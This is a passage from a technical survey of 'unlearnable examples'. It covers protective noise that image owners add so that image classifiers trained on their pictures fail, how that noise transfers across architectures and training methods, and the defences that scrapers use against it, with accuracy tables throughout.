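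### Transformers, mixers and shallow networks

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* covers a wider range of victims, all trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with noise of 8/255. The adversarial and error-minimising noise came from a ResNet-18 surrogate, while autoregressive noise needs no surrogate. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from 1998, and the last two victims have only fully connected layers. The figures are percentage accuracies on clean test data.

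| Victim | Clean data | Adversarial poisoning | Error-minimising noise | Autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 11.21 | 24.17 | 17.41 |
| Wide ResNet | 96.03 | 11.28 | 24.25 | 14.62 |
| Vision transformer | 90.92 | 24.21 | 27.35 | 24.16 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 31.38 | 26.30 | 73.33 |
| Three-layer network | 62.12 | 61.03 | 28.54 | 62.02 |
| Two-layer network | 56.15 | 55.78 | 32.50 | 56.75 |

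Adversarial poisoning is the strongest of the three against deep convolutional networks but barely affects the two fully connected ones. When trained on the protected pictures, a three-layer network reaches 61% accuracy, while a Wide ResNet reaches only 11%. Error-minimising noise is weaker against the deep networks but harms every victim in the table.

The likely reason is that the victim has to learn different things for each kind of noise to affect it. Error-minimising noise leaves a linear shortcut in the poisoned images, which even a very simple network can learn. Adversarial noise consists of patterns that the ResNet-18 surrogate uses to recognise classes. A small fully connected network may never learn to use those patterns, in which case attaching them to the wrong label doesn't reduce its accuracy.

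Linear-fit measurements in the same paper mostly agree with this and match the pattern that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found. TUE ("transferable unlearnable examples") is an exception. A linear classifier fitted all of TUE's images, yet the three-layer network still scored 56.55% after training on them. Unlike the linear classifier, the victims trained on flipped and cropped images, which may have disrupted TUE's shortcut.

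The vision transformer's partial resistance to adversarial poisoning did not recur on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy fell from 66.54% to 3.23%, slightly below the ResNet-18's 3.73%. Transformers therefore do not seem safe from noise made on a convolutional surrogate.

*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer designs, again with a ResNet-18 surrogate and CIFAR-10. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, MLP-Mixer passes information between image patches through fully connected layers, and Swin-T is a transformer that compares patches within small windows. Error-minimising noise reduced their accuracy to 15.39%, 11.71% and 24.22% respectively. TUE reduced a ResNet-18 to 10.03%, but the Swin-T only to 49.79%.

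Cai and colleagues' own noise brought all three down to between 10% and 16%. They remove a random band of spatial frequencies from the images at each step of making the noise, so the noise has to work at both coarse and fine scales. That could explain why it transfers to networks that divide up the image differently. Their comparison omits adversarial poisoning, so it has no figures for error-maximising noise against mixers or Swin transformers.

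### Victims that start from pretrained weights

Many people fine-tune a model instead of training one from scratch. They download a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, replace its last layer, and continue training it on their own pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that most protective noise loses much of its effect on fine-tuned victims.

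The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on protected ones. In the last column, the surrogate also started from ImageNet weights.

| Noise | Victim from scratch (%) | Pretrained victim (%) | Pretrained victim and surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 61.82 | 59.84 |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18 | 74.46 | 56.08 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 82.65 |
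| Synthetic separable | 13.54 | 54.20 | – |
| BAIT (Li and colleagues' method) | 10.18 | – | 14.40 |

A pretrained ResNet-18 scored 84.10% after fine-tuning on clean images, so TUE cost it less than two points.

Li and colleagues attribute the resistance to features the pretrained network already has. A network with random weights can lower its loss fastest by learning the noise. A pretrained network can already detect shapes and textures, so it can lower its loss by linking those to the labels. As they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the noise became steadily more effective. They also froze single blocks of the network during fine-tuning. Freezing either of the first two raised accuracy for several kinds of noise, which suggests that the noise does some of its damage by corrupting early features.

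The light fine-tuning may exaggerate the network's resistance to the noise. The 84.10% accuracy on clean images is about ten points below what a ResNet-18 usually reaches when trained from scratch. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weights may have stayed close to their starting values, which would limit how much the noise could change them.

Li and colleagues' comparison does not include adversarial poisoning. The closest evidence on error-maximising noise comes from Hapuarachchi and Xiong, whose pretrained ResNet-50 scored 76.56% after brief, gentle training on adversarially poisoned images. Pretraining probably weakens error-maximising noise too, but one result of this kind is not enough to estimate by how much.

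*FUSE* includes a more extreme case, CLIP, a large model trained on images paired with captions. Before training on any CIFAR-10 images, CLIP classified 79.21% of the test set correctly. Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned its last visual block and the pooling layer after it. Accuracy rose to 90.52% with clean images, 90.19% with error-minimising noise and 86.24% with their own noise, so even the strongest protection let CLIP gain seven percentage points from the protected images.

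### Noise that overrules the picture

BAIT, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, makes one pattern for each class and strengthens it until it can override what the picture shows. Write δᵢ for the pattern of class i. The surrogate first takes a training step on pictures of class i that carry δᵢ and have their correct label. Then the owner puts the pattern of another class, j, on the same pictures and solves

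minimise over δⱼ: L(f(x + δⱼ; θ′), j),

where θ′ is the surrogate's weights after that step. For example, a picture of a cat with the lorry pattern should make the surrogate answer "lorry". The two steps alternate until the patterns are finished.

The wrong class j is first the surrogate's most likely wrong class, then a random one, and finally the least likely one. Using all three stages instead of only the first lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy from 23.68% to 14.40%.

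BAIT uses wrong labels while making the noise, but in the published data, cat images carry the cat pattern and lorry images carry the lorry pattern. Because each pattern matches its label, BAIT is not error-maximising in the sense of adversarial poisoning. The victim learns a shortcut strong enough to compete with its pretrained features.

Protection was less complete on CIFAR-100, where a pretrained ResNet-18 scored 20.77%, compared with 55.73% when trained on clean data and 1% for random guessing. Protection also depended on perturbing every picture. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 left clean, the victim scored 71.88%, slightly more than the 67.57% it scored when trained on that tenth alone.

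Li and colleagues crafted the noise on an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate, and it carried over to victims pretrained on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, a victim pretrained on CIFAR-100 scored 20.58%, and one pretrained on images of house numbers scored 9.75%.

### Victims that learn by comparing images

The victims so far used the labels throughout training. In contrastive learning, a network first learns without them. The trainer makes two altered views of each picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both views similar features while keeping the features of different pictures apart, though some variants omit this separation. The trainer then freezes the network and uses the labels to fit a linear classifier to its features.

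*Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) tests four such methods: SimCLR, BYOL, MoCo and SimSiam. It also tests supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to decide which pictures should have similar features. All the victims in the table are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the noise of 8/255 was also made on a ResNet-18.

| Victim's training method | Clean data (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) | Adversarial poisoning (%) | Adversarial, stronger transformations (%) | Alternating method (%) |
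|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 94.59 | 18.47 | 6.94 | 10.44 | 37.34 |
| Supervised contrastive | 94.75 | 89.04 | 60.62 | 25.19 | 41.72 |
| SimCLR | 91.18 | 88.81 | 75.33 | 42.94 | 35.43 |
| BYOL | 92.00 | 89.31 | 76.66 | 48.61 | 38.61 |
| MoCo | 91.43 | 89.34 | 75.96 | 48.58 | 30.98 |
| SimSiam | 90.59 | 88.90 | 75.17 | 45.03 | 15.58 |

Error-minimising noise made for supervised training has almost no effect on the contrastive victims. Adversarial poisoning remains partly effective, but the four unsupervised methods still reach at least 75% accuracy. The architecture is the same in every row, so these differences come from how the victim learns.

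The mislabelled-feature account helps to explain the partial effect. In supervised training, when a picture of a cat contains frog patterns, every layer of the network learns to associate those patterns with the label "cat". A contrastive network can learn the same patterns without attaching them to any class. The wrong association forms only when the linear classifier is fitted, after the rest of the network has been frozen. Liu, Backes and Zhang did not test this explanation directly.

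Noise made for contrastive learning also fails against supervised victims. A supervised victim trained on data with noise made using SimCLR still scored 93.80%. Such noise may not carry over between contrastive methods either, since it cut a SimCLR victim to 38.70% but left a BYOL victim at 87.34%.

### Alternating between two ways of learning

Liu, Backes and Zhang aim for noise that lowers the victim's accuracy under whichever training method suffers least. They cannot try every method while making the noise, so they use two losses to stand for the rest. One is the usual cross-entropy. The other combines two properties that contrastive methods tend to share. Alignment is the squared distance between the features of two views of one picture,

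‖f(xᵃ) − f(xᵇ)‖²,

where xᵃ and xᵇ are the views. The second term, uniformity, is low when the features of different pictures are well spread out.

One surrogate network is trained with both losses, using a separate last layer for each. In each of 300 rounds, the network first trains on the noisy pictures with the contrastive loss, and five PGD steps change the noise to lower that loss further. The network then trains with the labels, and five more PGD steps change the noise to lower the cross-entropy. The noise is error-minimising because both sets of PGD steps lower a training loss.

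The highest accuracy under any of the six training methods fell to 41.72%, compared with 76.66% for adversarial poisoning. But protection against ordinary supervised training became much weaker, with accuracy rising from 6.94% to 37.34%. Making the noise also took 15.61 hours, compared with 0.63 hours for adversarial poisoning.

On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, there was no such trade-off. The alternating method reduced supervised victims to 3.45% accuracy and kept all six victims at or below 4.57%. Adversarial poisoning left the supervised victim at 17.55% and the most resistant one at 37.51%.

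Altering the pictures more heavily while making the noise is a simpler change that also helped on CIFAR-10. The column for stronger transformations shows an earlier method that does this with class-targeted adversarial noise. The highest accuracy fell to 48.61%, which is still seven points above the alternating method's result, and supervised victims stayed at 10.44%. The method took 1.52 hours. An owner who expects most people to train with labels would probably do better with this noise on CIFAR-10.

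### Why one shared network worked better than two

The alternating method depends heavily on using a single network. When Liu, Backes and Zhang alternated between separate supervised and contrastive surrogates, the highest accuracy was 84.11%. Making the two kinds of noise separately, each at half the budget, and adding them gave 92.12%. They suggest that noise made on one network acts like random noise for an unrelated one, whereas a shared network leads the search towards patterns that affect both kinds of training.

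They also tried adversarial noise for the supervised half, which required two networks because the adversarial surrogate has to finish training first. They conclude that error-maximising and error-minimising noise work against each other, but their results give this only limited support. Among the two-network versions, the one with adversarial noise did better, with a highest accuracy of 56.52% against 84.11%. Nearly all of its advantage came from supervised contrastive learning, where accuracy was 32.00% instead of 84.11%. Results for the other contrastive methods differed by about six points or less. Sharing the network therefore seems to matter more than using only one kind of noise.

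Changing the victim's architecture mattered much less. With noise from the shared ResNet-18, the highest accuracy was 42.60% for ResNet-34 victims, 44.81% for VGG-19s and 44.93% for DenseNet-121s.

### Mutual information as a measure of transfer

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* proposes one explanation for all these kinds of noise. Let Z be a network's features for a clean picture and Z′ its features for the poisoned version. Their mutual information is

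I(Z, Z′) = E[ log( p(Z, Z′) / (p(Z) p(Z′)) ) ],

where p is a probability density. It is zero if the poisoned features reveal nothing about the clean ones. On this account, noise works when it makes the two sets of features less informative about each other, because what the victim learns from one then helps it less with the other.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for hundreds of features at once, so the paper projects the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimates it along each direction with a histogram, and averages the results. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for error-minimising noise and 0.587 for adversarial poisoning. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends.

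The measure correlates with a poison's strength more closely than linear separability does. Its rank correlation with the loss of accuracy is 0.78, compared with 0.28 for how well a linear classifier fits the poisoned images and 0.03 for how well it fits the noise alone.

The drop in mutual information on one victim is less successful at showing which noise will work on other architectures, so it cannot replace tests on them. Adversarial poisoning and GUE, a method that treats protection as a game between owner and victim, lowered the ResNet-18's mutual information by nearly the same amount, 0.125 and 0.123. Yet a three-layer network reached 61.03% accuracy after adversarial poisoning and 16.97% after GUE. Autoregressive noise caused a larger drop in the ResNet-18's mutual information, 0.150, but hardly affected LeNet-5.

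The paper also measured mutual information inside networks of different depths. Error-minimising noise reduced it by 0.037 in a linear model and by 0.072 in a ResNet-18, while the loss of accuracy grew from 7 to 70 points. The accuracy losses differ largely because the linear model scored only 39.13% on clean data and so had little accuracy to lose. After poisoning, the two models scored 32.09% and 24.17%, a gap of about 8 points. The depth tests did not include adversarial poisoning, whose effect changes most between shallow and deep victims.

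Comparisons between families of networks are even less consistent. With the paper's own noise, mutual information fell by 0.195 in a vision transformer and 0.159 in a VGG-11, but the transformer was still more accurate, at 15.51% against 10.98%. The training method also matters. Error-minimising noise lowered the mutual information in a ResNet-18 by about 0.07 under both normal and adversarial training, but accuracy fell by 70 points with normal training and by only half a point with adversarial training.

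### Noise designed to lower mutual information

The account is more useful as a guide to making noise. The paper derives an upper bound on mutual information that falls as the poisoned features of each class become less spread out, assuming those features roughly follow a normal distribution. The derivation also assumes that the uncertainty remaining in the poisoned features once the clean ones are known is fixed, but in practice it could change too. For instance, halving every feature value would reduce the spread without changing the mutual information.

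The resulting method, MI-UE, alternates between training a ResNet-18 surrogate on the noisy pictures and adjusting the noise so that features within a class point in similar directions and features of different classes point in different directions. Noise from this single surrogate reduced the accuracy of all four deep convolutional victims to between 9.9% and 10.7%. Accuracy fell to 10.80% for LeNet-5, 14.16% for the three-layer network and 17.82% for the two-layer network.

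Adding a mutual-information penalty to adversarial poisoning lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%. The paper reports this combination only for a ResNet-18, whose accuracy was already low without the penalty. Testing it on the three-layer network would show whether the penalty also makes error-maximising noise work on more victim architectures.

### When more surrogates should help

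A wider ensemble is most promising when the victim uses patterns that the current surrogates lack and the owner can train a network that uses them. Fully connected victims are one example. Adversarial poisoning crafted on a ResNet-18 barely affects them, but noise from Yuan and Wu's wide-network surrogate did lower their accuracy. The distant encoder families in *RAPID* present a similar problem. One small perturbation would still have to mislead every kind of network at once, but MI-UE's results suggest that a perturbation limit of 8/255 is large enough for this.

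Adding VGG-16s to the surrogates may not be enough when the victim is a VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' mixed ensemble apparently included six VGG-16s and still did no better against a VGG-16 victim than checkpoints of a ResNet-18. A direct test would add VGG-16 checkpoints to the surrogates on CIFAR-100 at 2/255, where the exception occurred, and compare the result with that of a slightly larger noise budget.

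With pretrained victims, much of the mismatch comes from the victim's starting weights and from how the noise competes with features the victim has already learned. The objective used to craft the noise mattered more than the surrogate's weights. Giving the surrogate the victim's starting weights improved robust error-minimising noise by 18 points but changed the other two methods by two points or less. BAIT worked nearly as well with a randomly initialised surrogate, which left a pretrained victim at 22.83% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.77% for a pretrained surrogate.

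Adding more surrogates of the same kind is least likely to help against contrastive victims. Using thirty supervised networks would average out their individual quirks, but all thirty would still learn from labels in every layer. In the toy model of averaging, the extra networks would bring the noise closer to a limit set by what supervised and contrastive networks have in common. Raising that limit requires changing the procedure, such as by using stronger transformations or a surrogate that learns both from labels and contrastively.

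One can also try to avoid the mismatch by using no surrogate network. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) aim to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the data. They estimate it by checking how often similar pictures belong to different classes, then change the pictures to increase the estimate. When half of a CIFAR-10 training set carried their noise, accuracy fell to 69.68%, compared with 91.16% for training on the clean half alone.

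Although this method does not depend on any network, its guarantee does not extend to clean pictures, where the owner needs the victim to fail. Zhang and colleagues prove only that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed pictures does not fall.

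## What the victim can do about it

A victim who suspects protective noise can stop training early or retrain the last layer if they have clean images, or relabel the data if they have the owner's surrogate. Other countermeasures need only the protected images and more computation, and some restore most of the lost accuracy.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training stops the victim model from relying on non-robust features. The trainer repeatedly adds newly computed noise to the training images, up to a chosen radius, so a pattern that the trainer's own noise can reverse no longer helps lower the loss. If the radius is at least as large as the owner's budget, the clean version of each image also lies within the range that the network must classify correctly. Tao and colleagues proved that the network's loss on clean images is then at most its worst-case loss on the protected ones.

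In the earlier example with 101 coordinates, a victim who trains with a radius of 0.3 assumes that any coordinate could be off by as much as 0.3. That is enough to cancel the weak coordinates, whose averages are only 0.2 in size in the poisoned data, so the best weights use only the strong coordinate. Accuracy on clean points rises from 27% to 84%. It cannot reach the original 92% because ignoring the weak coordinates also discards their real information. With a radius of only 0.1, the weak coordinates keep some of their reversed weight, and accuracy is about 37%.

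Fowl and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 83.01% accuracy on clean images, even though its training data carried class-targeted noise of 8/255 crafted on one surrogate. Chen and colleagues got 82.51% in a similar test with noise crafted on several checkpoints, so ensembling does not defeat this defence. The argument above holds for any number of surrogates, because each clean image is still within 8/255 of its published version.

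Adversarial training itself causes most of the remaining accuracy loss. In tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 85.32% when trained on adversarially poisoned data and 87.16% when trained on clean data, while ordinary training on clean data gave 94.37%. Their version computes three noise steps for each training step, which takes roughly four times as many gradients as ordinary training. The accuracy loss is much larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training on clean images.

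A victim can reduce this loss of accuracy by choosing a smaller radius. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for several radii. The owner's budget was always 8/255. MI-UE is the paper's own noise, designed to lower mutual information.

| Radius in adversarial training | Clean data (%) | Adversarial poisoning (%) | MI-UE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
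| None | 94.45 | 11.21 | 9.95 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 22.48 | 17.39 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 88.14 | 31.79 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 85.48 | 45.55 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 82.70 | 70.56 |

Adversarial training with a radius of half the owner's perturbation budget restores accuracy to 88.14% on data protected by adversarial poisoning, about six points below ordinary training on clean data. However, the victim needs some clean images to find that radius, and a radius of 2/255 leaves the model useless. MI-UE resists this defense better at every radius, but the victim still reaches 70.56% when the radius matches the budget.

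Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, prove that a noise budget of four times the adversarial-training radius can be enough to create a linear shortcut that survives the training. The failure at 2/255 fits that ratio, but the proof does not explain it, because with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its conditions hold only for a radius of about 48/255 or more, and it covers noise with one pattern per class.

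In Chen and colleagues' tests, only one mixture withstood adversarial training with a radius of 8/255. It combined their usual noise with a change of unlimited size to a single pixel, and the ResNet-18's accuracy was 13.19%. Such a change puts the clean picture far outside the radius. When the victim instead used a version of adversarial training that limits the overall size of the noise, accuracy rose to 71.01%.

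The pixel is probably the main reason adversarial training fails on Chen and colleagues' mixture. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adversarially trained a network on images whose only perturbation was one changed pixel, the same for every image in a class, and its accuracy was 11.77%. But they also raised accuracy on that dataset to 87.94% with orthogonal projection, a defence that takes much less computation. Chen and colleagues do not report how well orthogonal projection works against their mixture.

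### Changing the images during training

Changes to training that need less compute helped little in the early tests. The table combines Fowl and colleagues' results for class-targeted noise crafted on one surrogate with Chen and colleagues' results for noise crafted on several checkpoints. The noise budget is 8/255, and all figures are a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Victim's training | One surrogate (%) | Several checkpoints (%) |
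|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.25 | 4.73 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94 | 9.95 |
| Added random noise | 6.55 | 2.89 |
| Mixup | 15.86 | 10.06 |
| CutMix | 10.09 | 4.47 |
| Cutout | 8.11 | 5.51 |
| Private training | 24.61 | 4.60 |
| Adversarial training | 83.01 | 82.51 |

Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another, and Cutout deletes a patch. None of them separates the poisoning noise from its label. A blended picture contains both pictures' poisoning noise in the same proportions as their labels, and a picture with a patch deleted still has the noise everywhere else. Differentially private training clips the gradients and adds random noise to them so that no single image has much influence on the model, but this helps little when thousands of images in a class all reinforce the same false association.

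Stronger augmentation works better if the victim chooses the changes adversarially. UEraser (2023) makes several copies of each picture and alters them heavily by distorting colours, swapping colour channels and making other random changes. In the first part of training, it keeps only the copy with the highest loss. The loss is low when the noise survives the alterations as an easy pattern, so this choice favours copies in which the noise no longer predicts the label.

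Reported accuracies for UEraser against adversarial poisoning differ widely. Zhu and colleagues measured 47.46% on CIFAR-10. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, measured 88.39%, and 89.74% against Chen and colleagues' noise. They trained for 200 epochs and kept the highest-loss copies for the first 50, so the longer schedule may explain part of the difference. They do not report an undefended victim's accuracy on the same files, so it is hard to tell whether the noise was at full strength. If their figures are right, augmentation now recovers more accuracy than adversarial training does at 8/255, and it lowers accuracy only slightly on clean data, where UEraser scored 91.93%.

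In Dang and colleagues' method, the victim also uses a surrogate, a network trained on protected images until it relies on the noise. The victim then uses gradients to search up to 18 image operations for combinations that raise the network's loss. The method worked less well than UEraser's fixed set. Alterations found by searching on error-minimising noise gave 78.06% accuracy against Chen and colleagues' noise, so the countermeasure also has trouble transferring from one kind of noise to another.

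Error-maximising noise was also the most resistant to a method that Zhu and colleagues propose. They adversarially train a small two-layer network, use it to add one fixed layer of new noise to the protected images, and then train the real network with strong cropping and recolouring. The real network reached 61.19% accuracy when trained on images with error-maximising noise, and between 79% and 94% with the seven other kinds. The new noise disrupts patterns that a very simple network can use, but error-maximising noise also contains features that deeper networks use.

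### Cleaning the images first

Purification tries to remove the noise before training, so that the victim can then train as usual. The simplest method is to save the pictures as low-quality JPEG files. The compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, and much of the noise with it. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on compressed CIFAR-10 images with adversarial poisoning reached 84.99% accuracy. (This is not the Yu group that proposed the shortcut account.) Training on compressed clean images gave 85.47%, so nearly all the remaining loss came from the lower picture quality.

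Another method, AVATAR, passes the pictures through a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noisy pictures into realistic ones. In the same tests, it restored accuracy to 89.13% after adversarial poisoning. But its diffusion model was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and a victim who has those hardly needs the protected copies. A fairer test would use a diffusion model trained on a different but similar collection.

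Yu and colleagues' own method, D-VAE, needs no clean images. It trains an autoencoder on the protected pictures. An encoder turns each picture into a short code, a decoder rebuilds the picture from the code, and a penalty limits how much information the code can carry. Suppose a feature's averages for two classes are 2δ apart and its standard deviation within each class is σ. With r = δ/σ, the information needed to encode the feature exactly, as the penalty measures it, is between

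½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²).

A feature with r = 0.1 requires a rate of at most 0.005, while one with r = 10 requires between 1.6 and 2.3. Under a tight limit, the code therefore distorts the features that separate the classes most cleanly. Strong protective noise tends to produce such features.

D-VAE also has a second decoder that estimates the noise from the code and the picture's label. The victim subtracts this estimate, trains a new autoencoder with a looser limit, subtracts again and keeps the rebuilt pictures. Subtraction hardly helps against error-maximising noise, which varies too much between pictures of a class. The final rebuilding raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 23.02% to 90.48% with noise from one surrogate, and from 5.29% to 90.74% with noise from several checkpoints.

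CIFAR-100 is a harder test. These are Yu and colleagues' figures for a ResNet-18, again with noise of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean data (%) | One surrogate (%) | Several checkpoints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.61 | 13.44 | 4.66 |
| Adversarial training | 59.65 | 57.91 | 57.93 |
| UEraser | 69.09 | 35.10 | 27.77 |
| Best of three simple compressions | 71.59 | 57.33 | 57.76 |
| AVATAR | 61.09 | 60.47 | 59.80 |
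| D-VAE | 70.72 | 65.54 | 64.02 |

Using several checkpoints lowers the undefended victim's accuracy by almost nine points. It changes the result by less than two points against adversarial training, compression and purification, but by seven against UEraser. Even with the best defence, the victim's accuracy is about 12 points lower than with ordinary training on clean data, so the owner keeps some protection on this dataset.

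Purification has its clearest advantage on larger pictures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with adversarial poisoning, D-VAE recovered 76.56% and adversarial training 55.36%.

### Orthogonal projection

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed orthogonal projection to remove linear shortcuts. The victim first fits a linear classifier to the protected images. For CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix W with 3,072 rows, one per colour value, and ten columns, one per class. The victim then finds ten perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space as those columns, places them in a matrix Q, and replaces every image x with

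x − QQᵀx.

The projected images contain nothing along the directions that the linear classifier used, and the victim trains an ordinary network on them. This adds little computation, because a linear classifier trains quickly and the projection happens only once. Projection also removes some real information, and on clean data it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.37% to 90.16%.

Projection suits noise with one pattern per class. After training on these images, the linear classifier's weights look almost like the patterns themselves, so removing those directions removes the noise. Accuracy rose from 10.03% to 90.37% with one random pattern per class, and from 14.49% to 89.98% with one error-minimising pattern per class. Adversarial poisoning, which uses error-maximising noise, leaves no linear shortcut in the images, and accuracy rose only from 7.96% to 14.74%. A victim who doesn't know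 which kind of noise the owner used could try projection first because it takes little compute, but would still need another defence for error-maximising noise.

### Detecting the noise

A victim can also check a dataset for protective noise before applying a defence. Zhu and colleagues train a very simple network on the dataset and flag it if training accuracy exceeds 70%, because such a network cannot fit ordinary photographs well. A linear classifier reached 46.53% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 82.48% on images with error-maximising noise. A two-layer network reached 57.33% and 97.52%.

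The linear test is less reliable for this kind of noise than those figures suggest. On CIFAR-100, the linear model reached only 37.41% on images with error-maximising noise, far below the threshold and close to the 31.71% for clean images. Even on CIFAR-10, the adversarially poisoned images that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted with a linear classifier would have passed as clean. The two-layer network still detected the noise on CIFAR-100, reaching 83.34% on the poisoned images and 26.52% on clean ones. A fixed threshold also works only if the clean images would be hard for a simple network to fit, which isn't true of every dataset.

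Their other test avoids some of this difficulty. They shift every colour value in the training images up or down by half the brightness range, then test the network on unshifted held-out images from the same dataset. Networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached 42% to 49% accuracy, because the shift had spoiled the features they learned. Networks trained on images with error-maximising noise reached more than 99%, because the faint patterns carried over.

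A victim with a few trustworthy photographs can use a simpler test, which is to compare the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on held-out images from the download. The two should be about equal if the download is clean. If it is poisoned, the network scores close to 100% on the held-out images, which carry the same kind of noise, and near or below chance on the trusted ones. Twenty trusted photographs would usually be enough for a ten-class problem. A network with 90% accuracy would get ten or more of them wrong less than once in 100,000 tries, while a poisoned one would get most of them wrong. A large gap could also mean that the trusted photographs differ from the download in some other way, such as lighting or camera, so the two sets should be as similar as possible.

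### Mixing in clean images

The victim may have clean images from another source, or from before the owner began adding noise. Fowl and colleagues tested how much the protected images help such a victim. They kept part of each training set clean, perturbed the rest at 8/255, and trained a network on both parts or on the clean part alone.

| Share of images that are clean | CIFAR-10, clean part alone (%) | CIFAR-10, both parts (%) | ImageNet, clean part alone (%) | ImageNet, both parts (%) |
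|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

With 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the network still classified 85.34% of clean test images correctly, which is discouraging for an attacker who wants the model to fail. The network probably learns from the remaining clean training images to use the visible content whenever the noise is absent, as it always is at test time.

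A data owner instead wants the protected pictures to be worthless to anyone who takes them. The noise does fairly well by that standard. In the first row, 45,000 protected pictures added three points to the victim's accuracy, while clean versions of the same pictures would have added about twelve. The protected pictures added almost nothing in the second row and slightly lowered accuracy in the last two. A victim with plenty of clean data gains nothing by scraping the protected pictures, but one with only a little may still gain something.

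### Noise for part of a training set

*Beyond Full Poisoning* tries to make the model fail even when some of its training data is clean. It suggests that earlier methods struggle with this because their two objectives conflict. The victim's training lowers the loss on clean pictures, while the owner tries to raise the loss on other clean pictures from the same source.

Its method, parameter matching, gives the owner a different target. The owner trains a deliberately bad model on clean pictures plus wrongly labelled copies of the pictures to be protected. Call its weights after step t of training φₜ, and those of a surrogate trained on the clean pictures plus the noisy, correctly labelled ones θₜ. At each step, the owner adjusts the noise to reduce

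‖φₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁‖² / ‖φₜ₊₁ − φₜ‖²,

so that training on the mixture leads towards the bad model. The denominator keeps the measure useful late in training, when the weights change little. The owner does not need the victim's clean pictures but does need others like them.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the training set perturbed scored 60.2%, compared with 87.2% for adversarial poisoning. With 40% perturbed, it scored 72.0%. The surrogate was a small three-layer convolutional network. Against most victim models, it produced stronger noise than a ResNet-18 surrogate did, perhaps because it has fewer weights to match.

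These results required noise of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. At the usual limit, the victim's model still reached 90.9% accuracy with 80% of the images perturbed, so attackers still mostly lack a way to do damage with faint noise when they can perturb only part of the dataset.

The stronger noise also withstood several defences. With 80% of the images perturbed, adversarial training raised accuracy only to 63.4%, and orthogonal projection lowered it to 47.2%. But a victim who collects data from several sources can train a separate model on each and test the models on clean images. The model trained on the poisoned source does very badly, and this check identified that source every time. The victim can then drop the source, which defeats a saboteur but still satisfies a data owner who added the noise to keep their images from being used for training.

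### Pictures that are already public

A scraper can keep copies of public pictures, try each new defence as it appears and use whichever works best. For example, a scraper can now use D-VAE on pictures that an owner protected with adversarial poisoning and released in 2021, before D-VAE existed. The owner can put better noise on new pictures, but republishing an old one does not remove the copies that other people have saved.

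Better noise may not stay effective for long either. MI-UE dates from 2026 and holds up better against adversarial training than most earlier noise, but *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that AVATAR, a defense published three years earlier, restores models trained on MI-UE data to 86.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10.
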